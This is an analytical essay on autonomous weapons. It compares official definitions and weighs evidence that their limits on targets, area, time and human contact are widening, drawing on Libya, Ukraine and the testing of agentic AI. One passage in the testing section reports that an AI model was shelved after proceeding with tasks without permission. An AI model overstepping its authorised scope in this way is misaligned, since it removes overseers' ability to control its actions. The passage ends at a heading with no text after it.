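Hepworth and colleagues are more favourable to giving machines general orders. They argue that "meaningful human control", a common phrase in the debate, assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and they propose "meaningful human command" instead. But they find that machines can satisfy several of the principles of mission command only in some contexts. One of the principles is mutual trust, and while a commander has usually watched a patrol leader train and work, she would have to rely largely on test results to trust a machine.

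### Definitions of the most autonomous weapons

Several governments and writers have tried to define weapons at this extreme, and their definitions cover quite different systems. At the ICRC's 2014 meeting, one speaker described a "fully autonomous" weapon as one that people program and give a task "in a generic way", and that then operates without further intervention. This definition is close to the unset and overwide senses. There is little in it about how clever the machine is, and it doesn't specify how general a task must be to count as generic. The speaker assumed that such weapons could comply with IHL. A participant doubted that anyone could be fully confident of this if the weapon was unpredictable and unsupervised.

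Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions. Only Norway's, from 2017, depends on limits of space and time. Norway reserved "fully autonomous" for weapons that search for, identify and attack targets without an operator, and excluded existing weapons that work within "tightly constrained spatial and temporal limits". It gave no figures for these limits, so it is hard to say whether the Harpy, a loitering munition, would count as fully autonomous.

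*Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, a manual that the UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn, distinguished autonomous systems from automated ones by their ability to understand. An automated system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system understands "higher-level intent" and chooses among several courses of action to bring about the state of affairs its commander wants. Its overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be.

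A definition based on understanding a commander's intent doesn't depend on whether the weapon has limits. A drone that understood its commander's intent would qualify even if she confined it to one square kilometre for ten minutes, while the underwater vehicle that hunts for months with a fixed list of ships would not. A British statement of 2016 came closer to addressing limits, saying that such a weapon would not merely follow rules "within defined parameters". Taddeo and Blanchard point out that Britain kept its own definition when it later adopted NATO's, in which an autonomous system does act within defined parameters.

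The UK Ministry of Defence said in the manual that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and probably would not for many years, "if at all". That forecast is now dated. Software agents built on language models can break general instructions into steps and carry them out, so whether a machine "understands" intent depends increasingly on how the word is defined.

China set out five characteristics in 2018:

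1. The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations.

A Lawfare article called this a very narrow characterisation, and Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria technologically and logically implausible. It is hard to see why a state would build a weapon that learns but attacks regardless of target. That April, Chinese delegates told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that their country supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. Such a ban would have added very little, since IHL already forbids using a weapon that kills regardless of its target.

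The list reappears in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), where it now describes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. China suggests that states could prohibit weapons with all five characteristics, as they did blinding lasers. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. This version is better because it no longer implies that weapons outside the list raise no concerns, but it leaves a gap between the two groups. The German mine PARM doesn't learn, so it isn't "unacceptable", but its owners can't switch it off remotely, so it hardly seems "acceptable" either.

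Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, meant to cover autonomous weapons in general, requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal without another agent's direct intervention. The agent may also be able to change its "transition rules", which determine how it moves from one state to another. A loitering munition that stops searching when its three-hour timer runs out has changed its state. If it reset the timer to twelve hours, it would have changed a rule. The ability to change rules is much the same as having self-set parameters, but Taddeo and Blanchard say that a system with fixed rules can qualify. They exclude landmines, which in their view only react to a trigger.

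The next table shows how each definition would probably classify the three machines.

| Definition | Old minefield | Underwater vehicle | Drone force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC meeting's speaker | No | Only if nobody can recall it | Yes, if nobody can intervene |
| Norway, 2017 | Unclear: a tiny area but no time limit | Yes | Yes |
| Former UK doctrine | No | No | Yes, if it understands the aim |
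| China's five characteristics | Has perhaps four of the five | No | Only if it has all five |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | No | Yes | Yes |

Oddly, the minefield comes closer to China's list than the underwater vehicle does. It lacks only the ability to learn.

### Do demanding definitions prejudge the debate?

Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that require too much of the machine. In their November 2026 draft, they argue that a basic definition should be neutral in several ways. Among other things, it should not settle in advance whether the weapons are acceptable, and it should not be written to ensure that none exist yet.

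Britain's definition fails the second test because it reserved the term for machines that nobody had. The campaign group Article 36 says in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that it would have welcomed Britain's promise not to develop such weapons if the definition had been less far-fetched. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the definition seems to require something close to general artificial intelligence, which hardly any state would want in a weapon. France's 2016 definition had the same fault, since it stated that lethal autonomous weapons "do not currently exist".

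Lundgren and Wood direct their charge of prejudging mainly at Taddeo and Blanchard. They argue that a weapon that rewrites its own rules in use can't go through the testing that weapons law requires, so deploying it would be illegal. On their argument, anyone who accepts a definition with that feature has accepted a ban before the discussion starts.

The argument is sound for definitions that require learning in use, but Taddeo and Blanchard write only that a weapon "may" have this ability. Lundgren and Wood reply in effect that changing internal states is bad enough. That seems wrong, because a munition whose timer ends its search also changes its internal state, and nobody thinks the timer makes it untestable. Their better point is that Taddeo and Blanchard, in later papers, use the definition to support criticisms that do assume learning. Taddeo and Blanchard also make much the same complaint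 as Lundgren and Wood about the British definition, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

There is still a good case for giving the extreme weapons a separate name. The standard definition covers both a ship's gun and the drone force, which pose different dangers. To prohibit one and keep the other, states need words that separate them. To act before anyone builds the drone force, they also have to describe something that doesn't exist. They did something similar with blinding lasers, but the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Autonomy in weapons systems* calls those an exotic niche capability that states could give up with no perceived military loss, and few governments think that about autonomy.

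Lundgren and Wood accept part of this case. They want a broad basic definition to which people can add terms for particular purposes, and they say that a narrower definition of weapons that learn in use would help to pick out systems "worth pre-emptively banning". But they object to making such a feature part of the definition of every autonomous weapon. The danger of a separate name, as the British example illustrates, is that a government renounces the named weapons and treats everything else as harmless. States can avoid this by regulating the remaining weapons too.

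Lundgren and Wood discuss ten kinds of term that people might add to a definition, including whether a weapon learns, moves, swarms or targets people. None concerns how long or how widely it may search, though they say their list is incomplete. "With no end time set by people" and "able to change its own mission parameters" would be useful additions. The first states a fact without deciding whether the weapon is lawful, and it passes the test about existence because old minefields already fit it. "With parameters too wide for its user to foresee the attacks" describes the danger to civilians most directly, but it would work less well as a definition. The law already requires reasonable foresight, so putting a weapon in this class would more or less declare its use unlawful.

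However, a missing end time is a feature of the mission. The navy could set an end time for its underwater vehicle, which would then leave the category without any change to its hardware or software. Lundgren and Wood raise a similar difficulty about Taddeo and Blanchard's requirement that the weapon be "deployed with the purpose of" using force, since an armed drone sent only to observe would not count as an autonomous weapon on that flight. The ability to rewrite mission parameters, by contrast, is part of the weapon's design, so reviewers can look for it before anyone uses the weapon, and it remains until somebody changes the software.

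## The evidence that the limits are widening

Three surveys published between 2016 and 2021 describe autonomous weapons whose uses were mostly narrow but might not stay that way. Proving a trend would require measuring the same limits in the same way at different times, which none of the surveys did. They are better evidence of what manufacturers were building. Evidence of use in war comes from Libya and Ukraine, but reports from there are often in doubt, so it helps to grade them. A report counts as confirmed if independent observers have established it, as claimed if it rests on the word of a maker, a user or an enemy, and as disputed if informed people contradict each other.

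### What the surveys found

The ICRC's background paper for its 2016 expert meeting found that many existing weapons were highly constrained in their tasks, targets or settings, as speakers had reported in 2014. It added another limit, the length of time they operated autonomously. At least 30 states had missile and rocket defences of this kind. The examples came from limited public sources and were only illustrations, so they don't show what share of the world's autonomous weapons was constrained.

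The ICRC thought that future weapons might operate outside tight limits on area and time, and might determine more of their own functions and targets. It said an armed force could take a weapon that already selects targets but waits for permission to fire, as some sentry guns do, and remove the need for permission with a software update. Somebody could also arm a commercial robot that already navigates by itself. The ICRC saw a trend towards autonomy in military robots, although people still selected and attacked targets by remote control with most of the armed ones.

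Boulanin and Verbruggen provided numbers a year later. Their dataset of April 2017 held 381 weapons and unarmed military robots with autonomous functions, which armed forces had deployed or were developing in 12 countries. In 154 of them, software carried out at least part of the targeting:

| What the software does | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
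| Helps an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Helps an operator, but may also be able to attack by itself | 31 |
| Finds targets from a system that is unarmed, or in one case possibly unarmed | 24 |

The 49 systems that could attack by themselves were 13 per cent of the dataset, but the dataset was incomplete and contained only systems with some autonomy, so this figure is a poor guide to weapons in general. If all 31 unclear cases could also attack by themselves, the total would be 80. Most of the 49 protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, usually under supervision.

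In their main findings, Boulanin and Verbruggen listed only one type of offensive weapon that could find and attack targets autonomously, the loitering munition. They knew of four in operation, all Israeli: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K. People set the loitering time, area and target category of each in advance. The last three also had a mode with an operator, and their users seemed to reserve the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences.

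The word "only" was too strong even in 2017. The same survey describes Britain's Brimstone, an area-searching missile that is hardly a defensive weapon, as operational, with no mode for an operator to approve the target. The count of four also depended on leaving out loitering munitions that could not stay up for more than 30 minutes. This excluded the American Switchblade, which loiters for 10 minutes and which the ICRC had listed as capable of autonomous attack. Repeating the count today with the same cut-off would miss many of the small munitions that have spread since.

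The survey contains one useful comparison over time. The original Harpy flies for about two and a half hours, while the Harpy NG can loiter for nine, so the time limit set by fuel has more than tripled within one family of weapons. But the survey also records that Germany, Britain and the United States all began work on loitering munitions that would attack autonomously, then cancelled them. The American Low Cost Autonomous Attack System program ran from 1990 to 2007. Cost and technical problems contributed to the cancellations, but controversy over autonomous targeting was a key reason, and the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

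### The campaign's ten examples

Kayser makes the most direct claim that the limits are widening. He wrote his December 2021 report for Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for new law on autonomous weapons, together with the Dutch peace organisation PAX. He reports that weapons can operate for longer and over wider areas, recognize more types of target, work together in larger numbers, and perform more tasks without a person. He illustrates these changes with ten systems, chosen for their variety.

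A campaign has an interest in finding such a trend, and ten chosen examples can't measure one. But Kayser is careful about what they show. He says that with most of the ten, a human still makes a decision at the point of attack, and that they are not necessarily autonomous weapons, though many could be configured to become so. He also warns that some companies use "autonomy" as a selling point while others play it down, so their brochures can overstate or understate how autonomous a system is.

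His own figures give little support to the claim about time and area, at least for weapons that fly. The five flying weapons in his report can stay up for 30 minutes to two hours, and the four with a published range can reach 15 to 100 km. The much older Harpy exceeds all of these figures.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the newer weapons are much smaller. A soldier can fire the Australian Drone 40 from a grenade launcher, and it can fly 20 km, whereas an ordinary grenade from the same launcher goes a few hundred metres. The biggest change is probably in who can have a searching weapon, and how many they can have. Even so, the Drone 40's manufacturer says it will never attack without human confirmation, and with a payload of 110 grams it flies for only about 12 minutes.

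Kayser's case is stronger on target profiles. The Harpy's receiver can find only things that emit radar. The manufacturer of the KUB, a Russian loitering munition, says an operator can upload an image of the type of target they want. If this works as advertised, a unit could change what the weapon looks for between missions without the manufacturer's help. The Turkish Kargu reportedly recognizes faces as well as objects.

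Several of the older findings are out of date. Israel Aerospace Industries announced the Mini Harpy in 2019 and advertises a "fully autonomous" option, so the list of four is too short. Boulanin and Verbruggen described machine learning for target recognition as experimental, but the South Korean company Hanwha Aerospace now makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, with software trained on more than 800,000 images. In an emergency, the missile can lock on to a fixed target without an operator. Other findings are less dated. Kayser wrote that most swarms were either remotely controlled or pre-programmed, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) still describes swarms that use AI to coordinate themselves as something that "may not be far over the horizon".

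In August 2021, the ICRC also distinguished between how armed forces were using autonomous weapons and how they were interested in using them, which the surveys sometimes blur. It told the GGE that armed forces mostly used these weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians and under close supervision (statement reprinted in Rešlová, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). It then described military interest in using them against a wider range of targets, over larger areas, for longer periods and in towns.

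### Software that only recommends targets

Some of the best-known military AI is not evidence that the limits are widening. Israel's Lavender system gives people a risk score from data such as their phone calls, social media connections and how often they move house, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A second system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Israel says that a person must approve every strike. If so, neither system is an autonomous weapon, because neither carries out attacks.

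The three limits don't apply to Lavender, which produces a list of names. It has no fuel, no search area and no moment of activation after which a strike may follow. Its main dangers are false matches and people who approve its suggestions without much thought. Wood and colleagues argue that such software may lead people to hand over the decision about who lives or dies, which they think is less likely with autonomous weapons.

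However, a system that recommends targets can also be carried on an armed drone. The US Air Force's Agile Condor is a computer pod that fits on the Reaper and uses machine learning on board to identify and "nominate" targets. One developer's video shows it recognizing a man's face and alerting an operator on the ground. The developers tested it on a Reaper in September 2020. Kayser suggests that the same processing could allow the drone to attack by itself, although nobody has said that it does. This is the ICRC's first route, in which the recognition software is already in place and only the permission step has to be removed.

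### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most widely reported possible autonomous attack on people took place in Libya. In late March 2020, forces of the UN-recognized Government of National Accord broke out of Tripoli and drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

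The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. Headlines soon announced that robots had begun to kill people on their own, but the UN panel's wording leaves a good deal open:

- **Which weapon attacked.** The word "or" means that ordinary armed drones under remote control may have carried out any particular strike. The government's forces were also using howitzers and rocket launchers.
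- **Whether the link was off.** A drone with programming to work without a link may still have had one.
- **What "find" meant.** According to Kayser, a user can enter a target's coordinates into the Kargu and let it go. In that case a person has chosen the place. But the manufacturer, STM, also advertises machine-learning software for use against vehicles and people, which would allow the drone to find its own.
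- **Whether anyone died.** The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel does not say so for certain.

An article in The Verge, which Rešlová reprints, says the UN panel reported that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drones. This seems to be a misreading, because the panel's sentence follows a reference to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems and appears to describe losses among those systems.

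Experts disagreed about the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that outsiders did not know whether it had been.

The Turkish side denied it. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* also reported the company's denial. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish armed forces had an unambiguous procedure for the final order to fire. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* adds that the allegations came from people whose names the panel kept confidential.

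These denials come from people with an interest in protecting an export. Demir's also describes the procedure of Turkey's own forces, while the panel attributed the offensive to Libyan forces. The denials don't quite rebut the panel's claim either, because somebody must also press a button to launch an autonomous weapon, and the question is whether a person chose the target after that.

Whether the attack was autonomous is therefore disputed. It isn't known who chose the targets, which were vehicles and probably people. The drone's published performance does limit the area and duration of an attack. It flies for 30 minutes at most, and with a range of 15 km it could reach anywhere in a circle of about 700 square kilometres. Its radio link works over only 5 to 10 km, so more than half of that circle is out of radio range. An ability to attack without a link would therefore be useful, but that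 doesn't show that anyone relied on it.

Better evidence may be hard to get in any future case. As Kallenborn put it, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". The difference is in the software and its settings, which the explosion will usually destroy.

### Drones that lose their link in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine jam radio signals heavily, and small attack drones often lose contact with their pilots in the last part of the flight. Several Ukrainian companies sell products meant to address this. TAF Drones says its "Last Mile module" allows precise targeting when communication fails or the target is moving, and The Fourth Law has a similar product.

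In the simplest version, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The pilot flies the drone by video and finds a vehicle.
2. The pilot marks the vehicle on the screen.
3. The module follows the marked patch of the image from one frame to the next and steers towards it.
4. If the signal fails, the module carries on to impact.

Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second and loses its signal 500 metres from the target. It then flies without the pilot's control for 25 seconds and doesn't search any area. Because the pilot chose the target, a drone used this way is closer to a homing missile and isn't an autonomous weapon under the US or ICRC definitions.

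But before the module, jamming would probably have ended the attack, so the need for a link worked as a rough limit on the weapon. With the module, the attack goes ahead despite jamming, and the pilot can no longer stop it. If the crew climb out with their hands up ten seconds before impact, nobody can call the drone off. This gap in human control is shorter than an artillery shell's, but the earlier drone didn't have it.

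Tracking can also turn into searching. If smoke hides the vehicle, the module might stop tracking, or it might look for the nearest thing that resembles the lost target, which could be a different vehicle. If a designer allowed it to keep looking for five minutes, the drone would fly 6 km at the same speed. If it could recognize vehicles up to 200 metres to either side, it would search about 2.4 square kilometres. With the same airframe, camera and warhead, a few lines of software would be enough to change a drone that finishes its pilot's attack into one that selects its own target.

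It is confirmed that Ukrainian companies market such modules. How well the modules work is a claim by their makers.

### Drones that search for themselves

In 2025 and 2026 there were reports that both Russia and Ukraine had drones that look for targets themselves. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, for example, said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets using AI.

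That account comes from an enemy, so the capability counts as claimed. It is still better evidence than a sales brochure, because an agency that recovers a wreck can examine the drone's camera and computer, and perhaps its software. But the wreck shows what the drone was able to do, and may not show what its users allowed it to do that day. They might have confined it to a short stretch of road where they already knew there were enemy trucks, or sent it to search a whole district for anything military. In both cases people would set the class of target and the drone would find the particular one, but the risks to nearby civilians would be very different. The area and the time without contact depend on those settings and on how long the battery or fuel lasts.

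If the reports are right, the limits have widened considerably since 2017. The autonomous loitering munitions in use then targeted air-defence radars, and few things on an ordinary road give off similar signals. A drone that recognizes vehicles by camera has to work among trucks, tractors and ambulances.

### Armed boats, vehicles and aircraft

Larger uncrewed systems could carry more weapons for longer. The table shows three that China and the United States had built or were testing by 2021, according to Kayser.

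| System | Who decides to attack | Area | Time without human contact | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARI, a Chinese armed boat | Reportedly the boat itself in some configurations, once it has its orders | Range of 926 km | Perhaps 12 hours at top speed | Submarines, ships and aircraft |
| Blowfish, a small Chinese helicopter | An operator, who approves the attack | Range of 25 km | At most its flight time of 1 hour | Vehicles, drones and people |
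| Robotic Combat Vehicle, a series of US Army prototypes | An operator, who fires by remote control | Within radio range | None | Mainly light vehicles for the smallest version |

The JARI would be the most significant of these if it worked as reported. Its range exceeds the Harpy's, and it could attack more than once because it could carry missiles, torpedoes and a cannon. But the claim is about capability in "certain configurations", and the boat is so small that it would probably operate alongside a crewed ship rather than cross an ocean alone.

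A Chinese newspaper reported that a group of Blowfish helicopters, after receiving "an order to attack", would engage the target autonomously and in coordination. A person has chosen the target if that order names one truck, but the helicopters choose if it covers every vehicle in a valley.

In 2021 each of the American vehicles needed two operators, one to drive and one to fire. The army reportedly aimed to have one person control several vehicles, with software finding the targets and the person only giving permission to engage. This would leave the area and duration as they were, but the operator would give each decision less attention.

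The United States also has a more autonomous weapon that attracts less notice, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. Wood and colleagues say it can select specific targets from a group of ships. People choose the group, so the missile has a much narrower search than its predecessor, the Tomahawk, had in the 1980s.

Several companies are developing uncrewed aircraft to fly as wingmen with a crewed fighter and take orders from its pilot. Wood and colleagues give Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and Turkey's Kizilelma as examples. Both are meant to perform many tasks autonomously, but the plan is generally not to send such aircraft out alone. A pilot in the same area would direct them, which keeps a human in fairly close contact if the link holds.

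The German company Helsing tested its Centaur software by giving it full control of a Swedish Gripen fighter in simulated air combat against another Gripen with a human pilot. A human on board supervised the software, which had learned by trial and error in a simulator, where Helsing says it gained decades' worth of experience in 24 hours. The test is evidence that software can fly and fight, but it provides very little evidence about whether software can decide whom to fight, because everyone had agreed on the single opposing aircraft beforehand.

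### Is it only the "last mile"?

Wood and colleagues read much of this evidence more soberly. They argue that people lump very different systems together as "AI", and that many weapons described as autonomous have only limited or "last mile" autonomy, which takes two forms. In the first, the weapon makes the final selection, but within highly specific parameters that people have already set. Such weapons, they say, are not "covering vast unbounded areas searching for targets". In the second, autonomy is a back-up for when the link to the operator fails. The main worries are then fairly ordinary ones about reliability.

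This fits the Ukrainian modules very well. It is also a reason not to treat each new product as a step towards a machine that roams at will, since adding 25 seconds of tracking to a drone does not make it any more able to plan a campaign.

"Last mile" has no fixed length. Wood and colleagues put both the Harpy and Brimstone in the first group, and the label covers a 25-second dive at a marked truck as well as a two-and-a-half-hour hunt for radars. Calling a weapon "last mile" therefore doesn't show that its limits are tight. That depends on how narrow the parameters are, and people can set parameters in advance for an area of 100 square kilometres or for a whole province.

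They are also describing the present use of these weapons, and they accept that AI makes possible more "open-ended, and lengthy deployments". They reserve a separate category, "full mission autonomy", for a weapon that receives a broad goal and plans its own attack, much like the imaginary drone force that chose its own objectives. Their examples are aircraft under development.

Their doubts about reliability apply to the constrained weapons too. They calculate that the Cheongeom's 800,000 training images would make less than ten hours of film, and ask whether that is enough for a missile that will probably kill people. The comparison is somewhat misleading, because neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, while 800,000 well-chosen pictures could show many vehicles and backgrounds. Still, the number alone isn't enough to judge how varied the pictures are, and a narrow task doesn't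 protect people if the missile locks on to the wrong vehicle.

On balance, the "last mile" reading is right about most weapons in use but understates the risk from target profiles. A weapon that stays within a small area for a few minutes can still be much more dangerous than a Harpy if it searches for vehicles or people where civilians live.

### Which limits have moved

The limits have widened most clearly in what weapons can recognize. The evidence for longer searches comes mainly from one family of munitions, and there is little sign that individual flying weapons search larger areas than they did in the 1980s. The table also includes the need for human contact, which is not one of the three limits but has often helped to enforce them.

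| Limit | What has moved | Systems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | From radar emissions to images of vehicles and people | KUB, Kargu-2, Cheongeom, V2U | Capability claimed by makers or an enemy; autonomous use in Libya disputed |
| Area | Little for single flying weapons; possibly more at sea | JARI | Claimed, and only for some configurations |
| Time | From about 2.5 to 9 hours in one family | Harpy and Harpy NG | Published performance figures |
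| Human contact | The attack can continue after the link fails | Ukrainian "last mile" modules | Sale confirmed; performance claimed by makers |

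## Whether future weapons will lack the limits

At the ICRC's 2014 meeting, people optimistic about the technology suggested that "fully autonomous" weapons were inevitable. The widening of target profiles since then might seem to support them. The case for expecting the limits to disappear has several parts, which people usually argue separately:

1. Armed forces gain from wider limits.
2. Technology will make wider limits workable.
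3. Each small extension makes the next one easier.
4. Rivalry punishes states that hold back.
5. Therefore, some future weapons will have no effective limits.

The four premises are partly true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. With one more premise, they imply a more modest conclusion that is nearly as worrying.

### What commanders would gain and lose

Paul Scharre, speaking for CNAS to states at the CCW in 2015, gave speed and lost communications as reasons armed forces might want weapons that choose their own targets. A crew facing a volley of missiles has no time to approve each shot. An operator who has lost the link to an uncrewed vehicle can't approve an attack on a tank it has just found. Speakers at the ICRC's meeting also said that autonomy might let fewer people achieve the same military effect, and mentioned its use in missions that are "dull, dirty, dangerous and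 deep".

These pressures affect different limits, and armed forces can often respond to them without widening any.

| Pressure | What it encourages | A response that keeps the limits tight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Firing without approval | Allow this only for short periods and close to the crew |
| Jamming | Attacking without a link | Use a link that carries very little data, or attack only fixed targets that a person has already approved |
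| Manpower | Fewer people per weapon | Automate the flying and keep people for choosing targets |
| Distance | Longer missions over larger areas | Let the weapon travel far but search only a small area at the end |

Scharre thought a link of 56 kilobits per second, about as fast as a 1990s dial-up modem, would let a person approve a target the vehicle had just found. At that speed, a 35-kilobyte photograph takes five seconds to send. But if there is no link at all and the targets move, neither response to jamming works, and Scharre accepted that autonomous weapons might then be desirable.

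The savings in manpower are also uncertain. One speaker at the ICRC's meeting thought that high purchase and maintenance costs might cancel them out.

Wider limits also make it harder for a commander to coordinate the weapon with her own troops, aircraft and artillery. If she sends a munition to hunt vehicles in a district for three days, she can't safely drive her own vehicles there until it stops. Even weapons with narrow tasks and crews at the controls have hit their own side, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which CNAS (2017) blames on "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

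A speaker at the ICRC's meeting expected supervised weapons to be more useful than unsupervised ones because armed forces need systematic control over their use of force. Others pointed out that allies may have different rules of engagement, and that an army could lose local support during a counter-insurgency if it used autonomous weapons in populated areas.

Enlarging the search area also stops helping once it covers everywhere the target could be. If a Tomahawk crew fired using a current report of a ship's position, the ship could be anywhere in about 2,400 square kilometres when the missile arrived. Letting the missile search 10,000 square kilometres would not have made it any more likely to find that ship, and would have brought more neutral ships within reach.

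Some commanders may accept these drawbacks. One speaker suggested that unsupervised weapons could be valuable against an overwhelming attack, or on a critical mission where the enemy had jammed communications, provided that the user was confident the weapons would do better than people. Weapons used deep under the sea or far behind enemy lines may also have no friendly forces nearby to hit by mistake. Armed forces therefore benefit from wider limits on some missions, but this gives them little reason to want the widest possible.

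### The difficulty of testing

Some of the technology for wider limits already exists. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) points out that a loitering munition may have no better sensor or software than a homing missile. The main technical differences are how long it flies and how much ground it covers. A manufacturer can therefore widen the search by fitting a larger fuel tank, but this does not help the weapon attack the right targets.

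Software is also getting better at recognition and planning. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing, but it is unclear how much confidence tests can give in software of this kind. The problem would be worse for a weapon that roamed widely.

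The truck-hunting munition shows why. Suppose its users will accept an average of 0.1 false matches per mission. In the short search of 20 square kilometres, it encounters 10 civilian lookalikes, so its error rate must be no more than 1 per cent. If testers show it about 300 lookalikes and it makes no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that it meets this standard. In the 30-day search of 2,000 square kilometres, it encounters 15,400 lookalikes, so its error rate must be no more than about 0.00065 per cent. To be equally confident that it meets this standard, testers would need to show it roughly 460,000 lookalikes without an error.

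This calculation assumes that the lookalikes in the test are a fair sample of those on the mission. For a mission in a small area this afternoon, testers can find out which vehicles normally drive there and test the munition on similar ones. For a hunt lasting months across several regions, they would have to sample villages, seasons and weather that nobody has yet chosen or can predict.

The enemy will also look for conditions that the testers missed. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, whose teaching material draws heavily on Frank Sauer's work, the neural networks used for image recognition have proved extremely susceptible to manipulation. In a 2016 report described in Markoff's *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Scharre argued that autonomous weapons could be uncontrollable in the real world, where enemies can hack and deceive them. If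 a weapon searches for targets for weeks, the enemy has that long to find out which paint or heat source fools it.

A weapon that plans its own attacks would be harder still to test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to see how far they would work for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps. The paper covers command and control rather than weapons, but much of the testing problem would be the same. Testers have to bound the possible behaviours well enough for a sample to represent them all, though they don't have to list every one in advance.

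Agents make this difficult because they choose their own sources and tools, and the output of one step becomes the input to the next. An agent with an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each step would complete 20 steps without an error only 82 per cent of the time. Test results may also no longer apply to an agent with a memory, as with software that keeps learning during a mission.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented practices don't support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They think mature methods could support narrower claims, such as claims about a mission with clear bounds. If the same is true of weapons, an armed force that wants good evidence of how its weapon will behave has a reason to limit the mission.

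General-purpose AI agents are not weapons, but some exceeded their authorised scope in 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, among other problems, according to a Reuters story on Channel NewsAsia, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

But armed forces don't always wait for good evidence before deploying a weapon. A participant at the ICRC's meeting worried that states would deploy autonomous weapons despite their limitations, or in settings the weapons weren't equipped for. A state at war might decide that a weapon that often hits the enemy is good enough.

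Whether technology makes wider limits "workable" depends on how much error a state will accept. Much of the technology is already available to a state that will accept a great deal of error, but the resulting weapon would be unpredictable in ways that commanders usually try to avoid. This weakens the claim that armed forces gain from wider limits. Nobody has yet shown how to test a weapon that a state could safely leave unsupervised for a month.

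### Function creep

A participant at the ICRC's 2014 meeting warned of "function creep" or "mission creep". An armed force might use a weapon designed for one limited setting in wider ones, or arm an autonomous system developed for another purpose.

This could happen without anyone making a dramatic decision. Suppose an army starts with a box 10 km by 10 km and a forty-minute search. After each year without a serious accident, it makes the sides of the box and the search a fifth longer, which seems modest to staff comparing the new settings with last year's. After ten years, the box measures 62 km by 62 km and the search lasts just over four hours. The area has grown 38-fold, and the area multiplied by the time about 237-fold.

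Money and staffing can have a similar effect. Once an army has bought an aircraft that can stay up all day, another hour of searching costs little. And if it has reassigned the people who used to approve strikes, it would have to find and train replacements before it could return to human approval.

But armed forces have not always moved towards weapons with fewer limits. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on its seeker and steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at ships they had already found, because they would probably have wasted it by sending it to search for one. Engineers greatly improved such seekers over the next seventy years, but Scharre and Horowitz found that people still chose the targets for nearly all guided weapons.

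The United States also retired its Tomahawk anti-ship missile and never deployed two experimental loitering munitions: LOCAAS, which searched for tanks, and Tacit Rainbow, which searched for radars. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz could find only one loitering munition in service, the Harpy. There are now many more, so the restraint didn't last everywhere, but the earlier cases show that a state can develop a weapon that searches for targets and then give it up.

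Armed forces can also add autonomy without widening the limits. For example, Scharre and Horowitz describe how better target recognition could help a munition hit only the target that a person had chosen. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting expected more autonomy to increase the need for supervision, because it would make weapons less predictable.

A limit that has gradually loosened is easier to restore if commanders set it than if designers built it in. A commander sets the parameters for each mission, so her successor can return to a forty-minute limit with a single order. But if a factory has delivered thousands of munitions with twelve-hour timers instead of three-hour ones, the army may have to update every one.

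Commanders also tend to copy the settings that worked last time, so even the mission parameters can drift. Some participants at the ICRC's meeting argued that it would be hard to ensure that armed forces used autonomous weapons only within tight constraints. Function creep is therefore a danger, but an accident, a legal review or a cautious commander can stop or reverse it. It leads to unlimited weapons only if it continues unchecked for long enough.

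### What rivalry rewards

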